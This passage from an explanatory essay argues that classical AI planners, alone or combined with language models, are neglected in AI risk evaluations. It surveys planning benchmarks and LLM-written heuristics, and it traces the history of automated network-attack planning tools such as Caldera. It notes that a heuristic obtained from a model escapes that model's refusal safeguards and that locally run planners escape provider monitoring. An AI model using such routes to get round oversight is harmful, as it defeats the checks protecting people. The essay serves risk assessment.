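# Automated planning without language models as a neglected source of dangerous capability

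## What automated planning is and why risk evaluations may miss it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a desired one. A program that does this is called a planner. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966 and the goal of giving a wheeled robot some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed a planner named STRIPS for that robot, Shakey, in 1971, and planners still describe actions in a simplified form of the STRIPS format. Engineers have since applied planning to elevators, factories, space missions and video games. They have also applied it to security testing, chemistry and military logistics, where a malicious person could use a good plan to do damage.

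Worry about dangerous AI now centres on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to generate language and code. Developers and governments test the most capable ones, called frontier models, for abilities that could help someone attack a network or build a weapon. Evaluators can easily overlook traditional planners, which contain no neural network and run on an ordinary computer. Whether this omission matters depends on what a planner can do and where it needs help.

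### A delivery problem

A planning task consists of the possible states of the world, the actions that lead from one state to another, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Aiello and Georgievski write a task as a tuple ⟨F, O, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts, O the set of actions, I the facts true at the start and G the facts wanted at the end. An action a applies in state s when pre(a) ⊆ s. It produces the state s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a) by adding the facts on its add list and then removing those on its delete list. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action applies in the state produced by the previous one, and the final state contains G.

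A simple planning problem might have one truck, one package and two cities, Leeds and York. The truck can be in either city, and the package can be in either city or inside the truck, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 states. Both start in Leeds. The goal is to have the package in York, which takes three actions: loading the package, driving to York and unloading it.

| Action | Must hold first | Becomes true | Stops being true |
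|---|---|---|---|
| Load in Leeds | Truck in Leeds, package in Leeds | Package in truck | Package in Leeds |
| Drive to York | Truck in Leeds | Truck in York | Truck in Leeds |
| Unload in York | Truck in York, package in truck | Package in York | Package in truck |

All six states can be drawn by hand, but larger problems have far too many. With 5 cities, 3 trucks and 10 packages, each truck can be in 5 places and each package in 8 (a city or a truck), so there are 5³ × 8¹⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹. A program that examined a million states a second would need about a day and a half to examine them all, and with one more package it would need about twelve days. Real fleets have far more states. Aiello and Georgievski give an example with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the load action alone has 45 million possible instances.

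Planners search through possible action sequences, either forwards from the starting state or backwards from the goal. A heuristic makes this practical by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, which determines which option the program explores next. A crude heuristic for deliveries counts two actions for each package waiting in the wrong city, which must be loaded and unloaded, and one for each package already on a truck. Modern planners derive their heuristics automatically from the description of the task. One common method is to ignore the delete lists, so that a truck that has driven from Leeds to York still counts as being in Leeds. The resulting problem is much easier to solve, and the length of its solution roughly indicates the length of the real one. Planning can still be slow, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and no known method is fast in every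 case for problems in that class.

Planners can still offer other guarantees. A sound planner returns only plans that work. A complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. An optimal one returns a plan that no other beats on length or cost. A five-step plan that drives the empty truck to York and back before loading it is valid but not optimal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models offer neither soundness nor completeness. The best language models now solve about as many standard planning tasks as the best planners, but planners keep a decisive lead when the task requires the shortest plan.

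### No domain model, no plan

All these guarantees apply to a formal description of the world, called a domain model, which the planner needs before it can start. The model defines the objects, actions, preconditions and effects, and the standard notation for writing one is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task consists of a domain file, which holds the general rules (what trucks are, what loading does), and a problem file, which holds the particular objects, starting state and goal.

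Suppose a delivery model omits the rule that the truck and the package must be in the same city for loading. If the truck is in York and the package is in Leeds, a sound, complete and optimal planner will return a two-step plan to load the package and then unload it. The plan is flawless under the model's rules, but a driver could not carry it out. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) states formally that a planner's guarantees hold relative to the model, provided that the model faithfully reflects the task.

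Writing a faithful model has traditionally been manual, time-consuming and dependent on expertise, according to *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026). *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) says that the benefits of planning remain largely confined to people fluent in symbolic logic and domain engineering. This has been reassuring for anyone worried about misuse, because a malicious novice can download a planner in minutes and still lack the model it needs.

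Language models are lowering that barrier, though unevenly. Balyo and colleagues gave six models from 2025 a finished domain model and 90 goals in plain English, half of which PDDL could not express in the given domain. The models handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, but Balyo and colleagues still thought an expert was needed to write the domain model itself. Laule and colleagues tried to automate that harder step. Their language-model agent received a plain description of a domain with the names of its actions, but no preconditions or effects, and had to write both PDDL files, using a planner and a syntax checker for feedback. On 106 problems from four domains it had not seen, the agent produced plans that worked in simulation 89.6% of the time, compared with at most 45.3% for their adaptations of earlier methods of this type.

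That is a large jump, but the test domains were favorable. Three of the four are planning classics (the Tower of Hanoi, an elevator, a satellite), and PDDL versions of such classics have been public for years. The fourth, sorting rings onto pegs, was new, and there language models frequently produced plans that moved a ring from underneath another ring, an error similar to the missing precondition above. Liu and colleagues' system stops refining a model once any planner finds a plan for a single sample problem, and the faulty delivery model would pass that check.

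### Relatives of the classical planner

The delivery example is classical planning, in which the situation is fully known, the effect of every action is certain, and only the planner's actions change anything. Several other kinds of program solve similar problems in different ways, and people discussing risk often fail to distinguish them.

Tree search starts from the current state and builds a tree of possible continuations, spending most effort on the promising branches. The Monte Carlo version evaluates a branch by simulating a sample of what might follow. It can run on a simulator without a written list of preconditions and effects, so it suits board games.

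Planning problems can also be solved with mathematical optimisation. The planner fixes the number of steps, creates a variable for the action at each step and for each fact at each moment, and writes the rules of the domain as constraints on those variables. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. In the single-package example, it finds no solution with one or two steps, but with three it finds load, drive, unload. Adding a quantity to minimise, such as fuel or hours, makes this the kind of scheduling that logistics firms do every day.

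Some planners learn. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to increase its reward, usually over a great many simulated attempts. Other programs infer a domain model from records of past actions. Neural networks can produce the plan directly or guide a classical planner's search, and neither use requires a language model. *LOOP* (2025) lists both among the main ways of combining neural and symbolic methods.

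A hybrid system here means one that divides the work between a language model and a planner, search program or other conventional software. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, sort these systems by whether the language model supplies the heuristic, proposes the plan, or writes the planning model that a planner then solves. In *LLM+P* (2023), an early example, the language model serves as the natural-language interface and a classical planner does the planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed having the language model generate candidate plans for a sound external program to check. That design has held up, although the claim that language models can't plan has not held up well. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model and its exploration software work out the starting state from what a robot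 sees, and Monte Carlo tree search plans from there under explicit PDDL rules.

### Capability tests and marginal risk

A capability test checks whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. One form is the uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the system, typically with ordinary internet access as the baseline. Evaluators make this comparison because they mostly care about marginal risk, the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the increase over the risk from "existing models or other technologies", and a planner is one of those technologies.

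In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into six steps: identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the uncertainties. They checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

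Risk evaluations that define an explicit baseline tend to include planners in it without assessing them separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without any use of LLMs and estimates it largely from historical frequencies and incident reports. This implies that the baseline reflects planners only to the extent that attackers have already used them, and leaves out what a planner could do for an attacker who had a good domain model.

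Testing a language model and a planner separately could miss the uplift from using them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice completes a dangerous task 2% of the time with or without a planner, because the novice cannot write the domain model. The success rate rises to 10% with a language model, and to 30% when the language model writes the domain model for a planner to solve. Uplift would be eight points in a study of the language model alone and zero in a study of the planner alone, so both studies would miss the other 20 points. But if the language model already plans about as well as the planner, the combined rate might be 11%, and leaving out the planner would miss only one point.

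### Four meanings of "neglected"

To call planners a neglected source of danger could mean any of these:

1. Nobody tests stand-alone planners for dangerous capabilities.
2. The law does not count them as advanced AI.
3. Testers examine language models without planners attached.
4. Nobody watches who uses planners.

These can be true or false independently, and they call for different remedies. On stand-alone testing, Bengio and colleagues confine their assessment to general-purpose AI, which they describe as resting on deep learning, and contrast it with narrow AI built for one task or a few similar ones. A classical planner fits neither category well, since the same program can route trucks or run elevators depending on its input file, yet it has learned nothing from data. Testing a planner is also difficult in practice because it has no dangerous capability to measure without a domain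 model. A tester would first have to write the dangerous model, which may be the most hazardous step.

The legal gap exists because some rules on advanced AI depend on how much computation was used in training, and nobody trains a classical planner. A legislature could close this gap by changing the definitions, without anyone running a test, and a laboratory could test planners whether or not the law covers them. Testing language models without planners may be a flaw in test design, and the invented numbers above illustrate its possible consequences.

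A company that hosts a language model can monitor users by logging their requests, and it can close their accounts. The planners in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. People can run such programs themselves, with no provider to monitor them or close their accounts. Kapoor and colleagues raise the same problem about language models that people download and run themselves.

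A sceptic can accept all of this and still see little cause for concern. Planners are more than fifty years old, each application needs its own expert model, and defenders have had decades to adjust and can run the same software. On this view, existing risk already includes the danger from planners. Kapoor and colleagues used the same reasoning about automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk from open language models to be low at the time because attackers had long had free penetration-testing frameworks and fuzzing tools, which bombard a program with malformed input. Evaluators also have limited hours, and language models change every few months while classical planners improve slowly.

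The existing estimate of risk from planners, though, reflects how attackers have used them so far, and the effort of writing domain models has presumably limited that use. If language models greatly reduce that effort, the estimate no longer holds, whether the added risk is attributed to planners or to language models. It is hard to judge from domains such as elevators and rings on pegs how fast the effort is falling in domains that matter for risk. A short description of an elevator or a ring puzzle contains nearly everything needed to write the domain model, whereas a chemist or a network specialist may have to establish the preconditions of actions by experiment.

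## Planners and language models on the same planning tasks

Once someone has written a domain model, a language model can read the same PDDL files as a planner and try to write the plan. If it succeeds as often as the planner, a risk evaluation loses little by leaving the planner out. Until recently, language models failed far too often to match planners, and researchers designed the early hybrids of the two to work around those failures.

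### Early failures and the first hybrids

In 2023 Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues published PlanBench, which tests language models on planning problems where a program can check every plan. The models often wrote plausible plans that failed the check, and they did worse when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that followed. In those studies, telling a model to reason step by step helped it stack blocks only when the prompt was narrowly tailored to that problem. Plans got worse when models criticised their own work, and better when the criticism came from a sound external checker.

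Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024. It puts such a checker in a loop with the language model, which proposes another plan whenever one fails the check. Suppose the model proposes driving the truck to York and then loading the package, which is still in Leeds. The checker reports that the truck and the package are in different cities, and the model might then move the loading to the start. Only plans that pass the check leave the loop, so the system is sound even if the model proposes many bad plans. It is not complete, because the model may never propose a plan that works.

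LLM+P (2023) uses a classical planner for the planning and a language model only to translate the problem into PDDL and the plan back into plain English. Translation may not need a frontier model. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. But any mistake in the translation carries over into the plan, as it did in the delivery model with the missing precondition.

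### The 360-task comparison

Newer language models plan much better than the ones that inspired these designs. The best evidence comes from *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) and its later version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which added newer models and stronger planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The largest block-stacking task has 477 blocks. Each language model received the two PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL then checked every plan, and a single impossible step made the whole plan a failure.

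Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Two winners of the 2023 competition, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, solved 234 and 227. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, a well-known planner from 2010, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Each language model had a single try, so Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show much, but the improvement from GPT-3.5 to Gemini is large.

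The near tie between GPT-5 and LAMA hides large differences between domains.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | The job | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks one at a time | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in an elevator | 45 | 35 | 28 |
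| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 led by 50 tasks in Spanner and Childsnack and trailed by 49 across five other domains. In Spanner, a worker walks one way down a corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. A heuristic that ignores delete lists treats a used spanner as still usable, so one spanner appears to be enough for every nut. The search then wastes time on plans in which the worker walks past spanners and cannot go back for them. The rules make clear that the worker should collect enough spanners first, and GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks.

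Planners still led in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, even with the newer language models in the comparison. Sokoban has no simple strategy, and a program has to search to avoid traps such as pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. Miconic is easier because the elevator can fetch passengers one after another, but the plans get long. LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps, and a language model can make a mistake at any step. Even so, the language models also produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

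Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string, as the PlanBench studies had done. Planners do not rely on the names, so their results did not change. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, just behind Scorpion Maidu, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with disguised names (28) than with the real ones (21), probably because single attempts are noisy.

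### Limits of the comparison

Testing a language model on new tasks keeps it from recalling a plan, but it may still recall a strategy, because the competition domains are public and textbooks have used Blocksworld for decades. Disguising the names removes only some of the clues, since stacking problems keep their structure whatever the blocks are called.

Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, regardless of length, so the comparison did not test optimal planning, where planners are strongest. They stopped LAMA at the first plan it found, although it can keep searching for shorter ones.

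Other features of the set-up probably understate what language models can do. With tools, a language model could have written a search program or run a planner itself. Today's best models would probably beat 245, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

None of the eight domains is dangerous. Corrêa and colleagues mention that existing PDDL domains include Caldera, which models attacks on computer networks, and Organic Synthesis, which models making molecules, but testing every domain would have cost too much. Results on those two would be more useful for evaluating risk than results on the eight tested domains.

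The tasks also provide all the information at the start and ask for one finished plan, while an agent at work has to act and notice what has changed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured that difference with 50 tasks in plain English and four language models. When a model had to write the full plan in advance, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it had to act through tools, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best set-up solved 40%, even though an agent could have made the plan first and then carried it out. The agents mostly acted without checking the current state. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. A complete planner can prove that no plan exists by exhausting the possibilities, at least when the task is small enough. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early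 2025, and frontier models would presumably do better.

### One processor core or a data centre

One processor core and 8 GiB of memory were enough for a planner. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 requires over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, more than 120 times as much. OpenAI and Google do not disclose the hardware behind GPT-5 and Gemini, but both companies run their models on very large clusters of GPUs.

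The user pays for little of this. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or 14 cents per task if that figure covers both the plain and the disguised versions, and the DeepSeek R1 experiments cost about $9. Someone who wanted a plan for a harmful purpose could afford either a language model or a planner. The hardware matters more for oversight than for cost, because a government can regulate the owner of a data centre.

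The comparison also illustrates the problem with legal rules based on training compute. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that used no training compute, came within 11 tasks of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training compute is therefore useless for comparing a language model's planning ability with a planner's, even if it is informative about language models.

One defense of such rules is that they target general ability, which a planner lacks on its own. This defense is weaker for a small language model joined to a planner. Where the small model can translate the task into the planner's input, the pair could plan about as well as a frontier model with a fraction of the training compute.

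### Heuristics written by language models

In LLM+P the language model has to translate every new problem, but a language model can also be used only during setup. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write a planner's heuristic as a Python function. The prompt contained the domain file, two practice tasks, example heuristics for two other domains and some of the planner's code. They sent it 25 times for each domain, ran the resulting functions on practice tasks and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used that function for every new task in the domain, without a language model.

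A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it cannot make a plan invalid, because the planner still checks every action's preconditions. In Spanner, DeepSeek R1's heuristic matches each loose nut with the nearest spanner still available, adds up the walking and the work, and adds a large penalty for any nut left without a spanner. This corrects the mistake of treating one spanner as enough for all the nuts. The planner solved 70 of 90 Spanner tasks with this heuristic, compared with 30 with each of six standard heuristics.

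Across eight domains, heuristic functions written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 tasks in Pyperplan, a slow planner built for teaching. In the same planner, FF, a standard heuristic that ignores the facts an action makes false, solved 243. Even in Fast Downward, a much faster planner, the best standard heuristic solved only 324. DeepSeek R1's functions also coped with far larger tasks than those used to select them. The practice tasks had at most 29 blocks, while the test tasks had up to 488. All the experiments cost about $7 in total. Small models were less useful. Nearly two thirds of the functions from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 crashed on every practice task, and its selected functions solved fewer tasks than FF.

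*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the approach to numeric planning, which handles quantities such as fuel, and describes the tasks in an ordinary programming language instead of PDDL. Some of its test problems are hard to express in PDDL.

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, almost eliminated the search. They wanted heuristics good enough for hill climbing, in which the program always moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. Hill climbing gets stuck in a state where no action lowers the estimate. A checker looked for such states in the practice tasks and showed the first one it found to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which then rewrote the heuristic. This took an average of 3.4 attempts per run instead of 25. The final heuristics solved 623 of 900 tasks, compared with 573 for the 2025 method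 using the same model and a full search, and 298 for FF. The program got stuck once in 2,700 test runs, and the other failures were due to the time limit.

These results allow a rough comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro as a planner and as a programmer. When it wrote the plans, it solved 68% of the tasks in eight domains. The heuristics it wrote solved 69% of tasks of similar size in the same domains, running on ordinary processors with five minutes per task. The tasks were not identical, so the one-point difference is not meaningful, but planning without the model does not seem to have lowered the success rate.

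Each of these heuristics works in only one domain. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models rewrite general-purpose heuristics in C++ over 320 rounds, using the more successful versions as starting points for new ones. The best new heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks in domains not used to develop it, while the best of 19 existing heuristics solved 352. Each run cost between $16 and $33 in model fees. The gain is modest, but such a heuristic works for any domain model in the supported format, including one never given to a language model.

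### Shortest plans

Language models have also begun to help with optimal planning. A standard search method, A*, returns a shortest plan if its heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining. Such a heuristic is called admissible, and testing it on practice tasks cannot prove that it is, however many are used. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, avoided this problem by having a language model write programs that choose which facts to keep in simplified versions of the task. Estimates derived from those versions are always admissible. The programs matched or beat the best existing method in four of seven domains.

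Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, instead had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the heuristic and a proof that it is admissible, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. For the elevator domain the heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers waiting, R the number riding and F the number of other floors the elevator must still visit. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each rider has to leave, and each floor needs at least one move. Suppose the elevator is on floor 1 with one rider, two people are waiting on floor 3, and all three want floor 5. Then h = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The shortest plan also has seven actions: a move, two boardings, another move and three exits.

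With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. Much of the gap comes from the Spanner domain, but without it LeanPlan still solved more tasks, 209 to 191. LeanPlan also solved 67 of 270 tasks in three domains that were unpublished before the experiment, while Scorpion solved 51. Results on unpublished domains are better evidence against mere recall than results on tasks with disguised names. Developing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and cost about $17 per domain.

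### Testing the model without its programs

Scoring the plans a language model writes measures how well the model plans, but not how well a planner would do with a heuristic from the same model. The two results are close for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they may not be for a model that plans badly and programs well. DeepSeek R1 may be such a model. Its heuristics beat every standard one in the 2025 study, while its own plans solved fewer tasks than LAMA's.

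Safeguards on the model also don't cover use of the heuristic once it exists. A company can train a model to refuse requests for harmful plans, but it cannot recall the Python file that contains the heuristic, and anyone with a copy can use it on new tasks in the domain without sending the model another request. For a general-purpose heuristic such as Gestrin and Seipp's, even the original request contains nothing about the domain in which someone will later use the heuristic.

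A heuristic mainly makes a planner faster, which limits the danger it can add. If an existing planner already solves a task in seconds, a better heuristic adds almost nothing, and without an accurate domain model it adds nothing. It would matter where someone has a good domain model but the search is too slow. These experiments used only harmless benchmarks, so they do not show how common that situation is among dangerous tasks. An evaluator with a suitable domain model could test for it by running the same planner with and without a heuristic from the language model. At LeanPlan's prices, the heuristic would cost less than $20, far less than the cost of the expert time needed to write the domain model.

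## Attack planning and vulnerability search without language models

Computer security is one of the few fields in which researchers have openly written domain models of harmful actions, and they did so to help defenders. A company can hire people to run a penetration test, an authorised attack that reveals weaknesses in its network, but skilled testers are scarce and networks change constantly. A penetration test also closely resembles a planning task. The tester starts with some access, each move has preconditions and yields new access or information, and the goal might be to read a protected document.

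### An insider in a small office

*Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) introduced this problem to the planning field. Its example is an office with four computers, a firewall and a document server, where a malicious employee named Bob wants to read a secret document. The PDDL model had 56 actions and covered rooms, keys and trust between colleagues as well as computers, so a plan could combine technical attacks with looking over someone's shoulder.

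The planner found nine different attacks of 18 to 44 steps, each in under five seconds. After each attack, the researchers changed a line or two of the model to represent a countermeasure and ran the planner again. After seven attacks, the planner found no more that Bob could carry out. The researchers then made the system administrator a second conspirator, and the planner found the last two. An earlier method had taken two hours on a network with two servers and eight exploits (techniques that take advantage of a particular flaw). It drew an attack graph, a map of every sequence of moves an attacker could make, whereas a planner only has to find one sequence that works.

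People supplied nearly all of the planner's information. Boddy and colleagues wrote the model by hand, with help from experts in the US intelligence community, and adjusted it to suit the planner's heuristic. They also had to decide how much detail to include. If the model had too little, a plan might consist of taking over the server and reading the document, which is no use to a defender. Adding too much slowed planning, and they wrote that very detailed models "have a very short half-life", because even a minor change to the network meant extensive rework.

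The experts who reviewed the model thought a realistic one would need to be about ten times larger. Enlarging the model is laborious because its actions interact. A modeller who adds a way to recover leftover data from a disk must also revise every existing action that could leave such data behind. Planning time also rose steeply with the number of people, computers, files and other objects, from 0.6 seconds for 83 objects to more than two and a half minutes for 231, when the test machine ran out of memory.

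In *Simulated Penetration Testing*, a survey of this research, Hoffmann (2015) warns that a planner's failure to find an attack does not prove that a network is safe, because no model can fully capture a modern network.

### A planner inside a commercial product

Core Security, a company that sells penetration-testing software, avoided writing much of its planning model by hand. Its product, Core Impact, already had a library of exploits with a record of the systems each one worked on. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013; first presented in 2010) describes a program that converted those records into PDDL actions and the product's information about the target network into a starting state. A standard planner found a route to the target machine, and Core Impact then carried out the plan. Almost 300 exploits became about 1,800 actions, because each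 exploit needed a separate action for each operating system it could attack.

On a desktop computer, the planner took 25 seconds to plan an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines. It could also find plans of more than 60 steps, in which the attacker had to take over a chain of machines to reach the last one. According to a 2005 review that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues cite, most attack-graph methods had handled networks of fewer than 20 machines.

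These figures make the planner look more capable than it is, because the problem has an unusually simple structure. Core Security adapted a planner written by Hoffmann, whose survey explains that each exploit takes the attacker from a machine they control to one more machine, and that the attacker never loses a machine. With a single target, finding the best plan is the same as finding the shortest route on a road map, which an algorithm published by Edsger Dijkstra in 1959 can do. Core Security used a planner largely because it saved development time and would be easy to extend. The hard part was the exploit library, which people had to write, test and update.

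The planner also needed a description of the network. Core Impact scanned the network first and gave the planner the most plausible configuration of every machine, which the planner treated as certain. Exploits sometimes fail even when the configuration is right, and a classical plan contains no alternative if one does. According to Hoffmann, the product's main purpose was to direct security staff to the most serious problems in a large network. These limitations mattered less for that purpose, because the plan only had to be plausible enough for a person to check.

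### Planning with incomplete knowledge

An outside attacker does not know at first what software each machine runs. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, modelled this uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the true state is hidden, and the planner assigns a probability to each possible state. Scanning a machine is an action with its own penalty, and the result changes the probabilities. The planner produces a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible series of observations.

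Their small example has one target machine and two exploits, and a single protection mechanism can block both. Success earns 100 points and each attempt deducts 10. At one stage the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 and it is worth trying. If the first exploit has failed, the protection is probably switched on, and the second exploit's chance falls to about 5%. Its expected value is then 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so the policy is to stop, an adjustment that a classical plan cannot make.

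Such flexibility takes a lot of computation. The example has 20 states for a single machine, so a network of n similar machines has 20ⁿ states. That is 64 million for six machines and about 10¹³⁰ for a hundred. Sarraute and colleagues could compare their results with the full model only on networks of up to six machines. For larger networks, they solved a small POMDP for each machine separately and combined the results. On the small networks, this shortcut reduced the value of the policy by about 2% on average and 14% at worst. With roughly 100 machines and 100 exploits, it took under 37 seconds.

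The planner still started with the layout of the network and the rules of every firewall. A company testing its own network has that information, but an intruder usually doesn't. The planner also needed a probability for every possible configuration. Sarraute and colleagues calculated these from the previous test and a simple model of how often people update their software. They admitted that this model was unrealistic. In 2015 Hoffmann still described the question of where to get the initial probabilities as "wide open".

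A compromise that needs less computation gives each exploit a fixed chance of success and leaves out the hidden configurations. But a failed attempt then doesn't lower the planner's estimate that the same exploit will work next time. In this model, an exploit with a 30% chance of success has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even if the real machine is immune to it. Hoffmann suggested allowing each exploit only once per machine.

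In *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2019) used models with fixed probabilities to choose defences. Given a budget, their program looks for the fixes that most reduce the chance of success of the attacker's best remaining plan. They derived most of the model from network scans and public databases of software flaws, and entered only the network's layout by hand. The databases did not distinguish flaws that give an attacker control of a machine from some less serious ones, so the model treated them alike.

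People could partly automate the building of attack models before language models were good at it, if they accepted some inaccuracy. The practice has spread slowly. *CVE2AP* (2026) reports that most approaches to attack planning in PDDL still assume a hand-built model.

### Caldera

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, built Caldera to imitate what an intruder does after getting into a network. Applebaum, Miller and colleagues (2016) tested its planner in simulation and reported that the tool was already helping to find weaknesses and train defenders.

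Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018) argued in *Automated Adversary Emulation* that earlier planners had dealt with only the easier kind of uncertainty, such as whether an exploit will work. A planner can allow for both outcomes in advance, but it can't list the accounts and computers an intruder will come across, because it has no names for them at the start. Miller and colleagues called this second kind unbounded uncertainty and concluded that an attacker usually can't plan the whole operation beforehand. Caldera therefore made short plans, carried out only the first action of the best one, added whatever it discovered to its model of the network, and planned again.

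To compare plans, it used the score

S = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

where R(aᵢ) is the reward that a person has assigned to the action at step i. Suppose a plan has two actions, with rewards of 6 and 1. It scores 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 with the valuable action first and 1 + 3 = 4 with it second, so Caldera favoured early gains. Real intruders are sometimes more patient, as Miller and colleagues acknowledged. Making Caldera pursue one particular machine took a lot of manual work on the rewards.

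This design was an advance because it did not need a map of the network. Miller and colleagues reported that Caldera could take over whole laboratory networks, though they had run no rigorous trials. They also wrote that the method "blows up combinatorially" on larger problems. An earlier version, which guessed at the unseen parts of the network and simulated the consequences, had worked well in small experiments but was too slow for the real tool.

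Caldera still depended on people for its starting access and its techniques. According to MITRE's *CALDERA Automating Adversary Emulation* (2017), the operator prepares for a run by installing Caldera's software on the network's computers and choosing what the simulated intruder can do. Caldera stops when it has exhausted those options.

Developers later added techniques to Caldera faster than they could write the full preconditions and effects that traditional planning requires. The default is now a simpler "batch" planner, and according to Caldera's *How to Build Planners*, anyone who wants decision logic that the existing planners lack has to write a new one. Caldera did poorly on a later benchmark. In 2005, Boddy and colleagues worried about domain models going out of date. In Caldera, a working tool, developers seem to have moved away from goal-directed planning because such models took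 too much effort to write.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

All these planners choose among techniques that people have already developed. Finding a new flaw in a program requires a different kind of search. In August 2016 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines had to find such flaws without human help.

Seven teams each entered a machine. DARPA gave the machines unfamiliar compiled programs without the source code. Each machine had to find flaws, repair its own copies of the programs and prove that its rivals' copies were still vulnerable. The score for each program was the product of three numbers, which measured how well the machine kept the program working, kept it secure and exposed flaws in rivals' copies. A patch that stopped every attack but also stopped the program from working therefore earned nothing.

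The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. It won $2 million even though it malfunctioned for part of the final.

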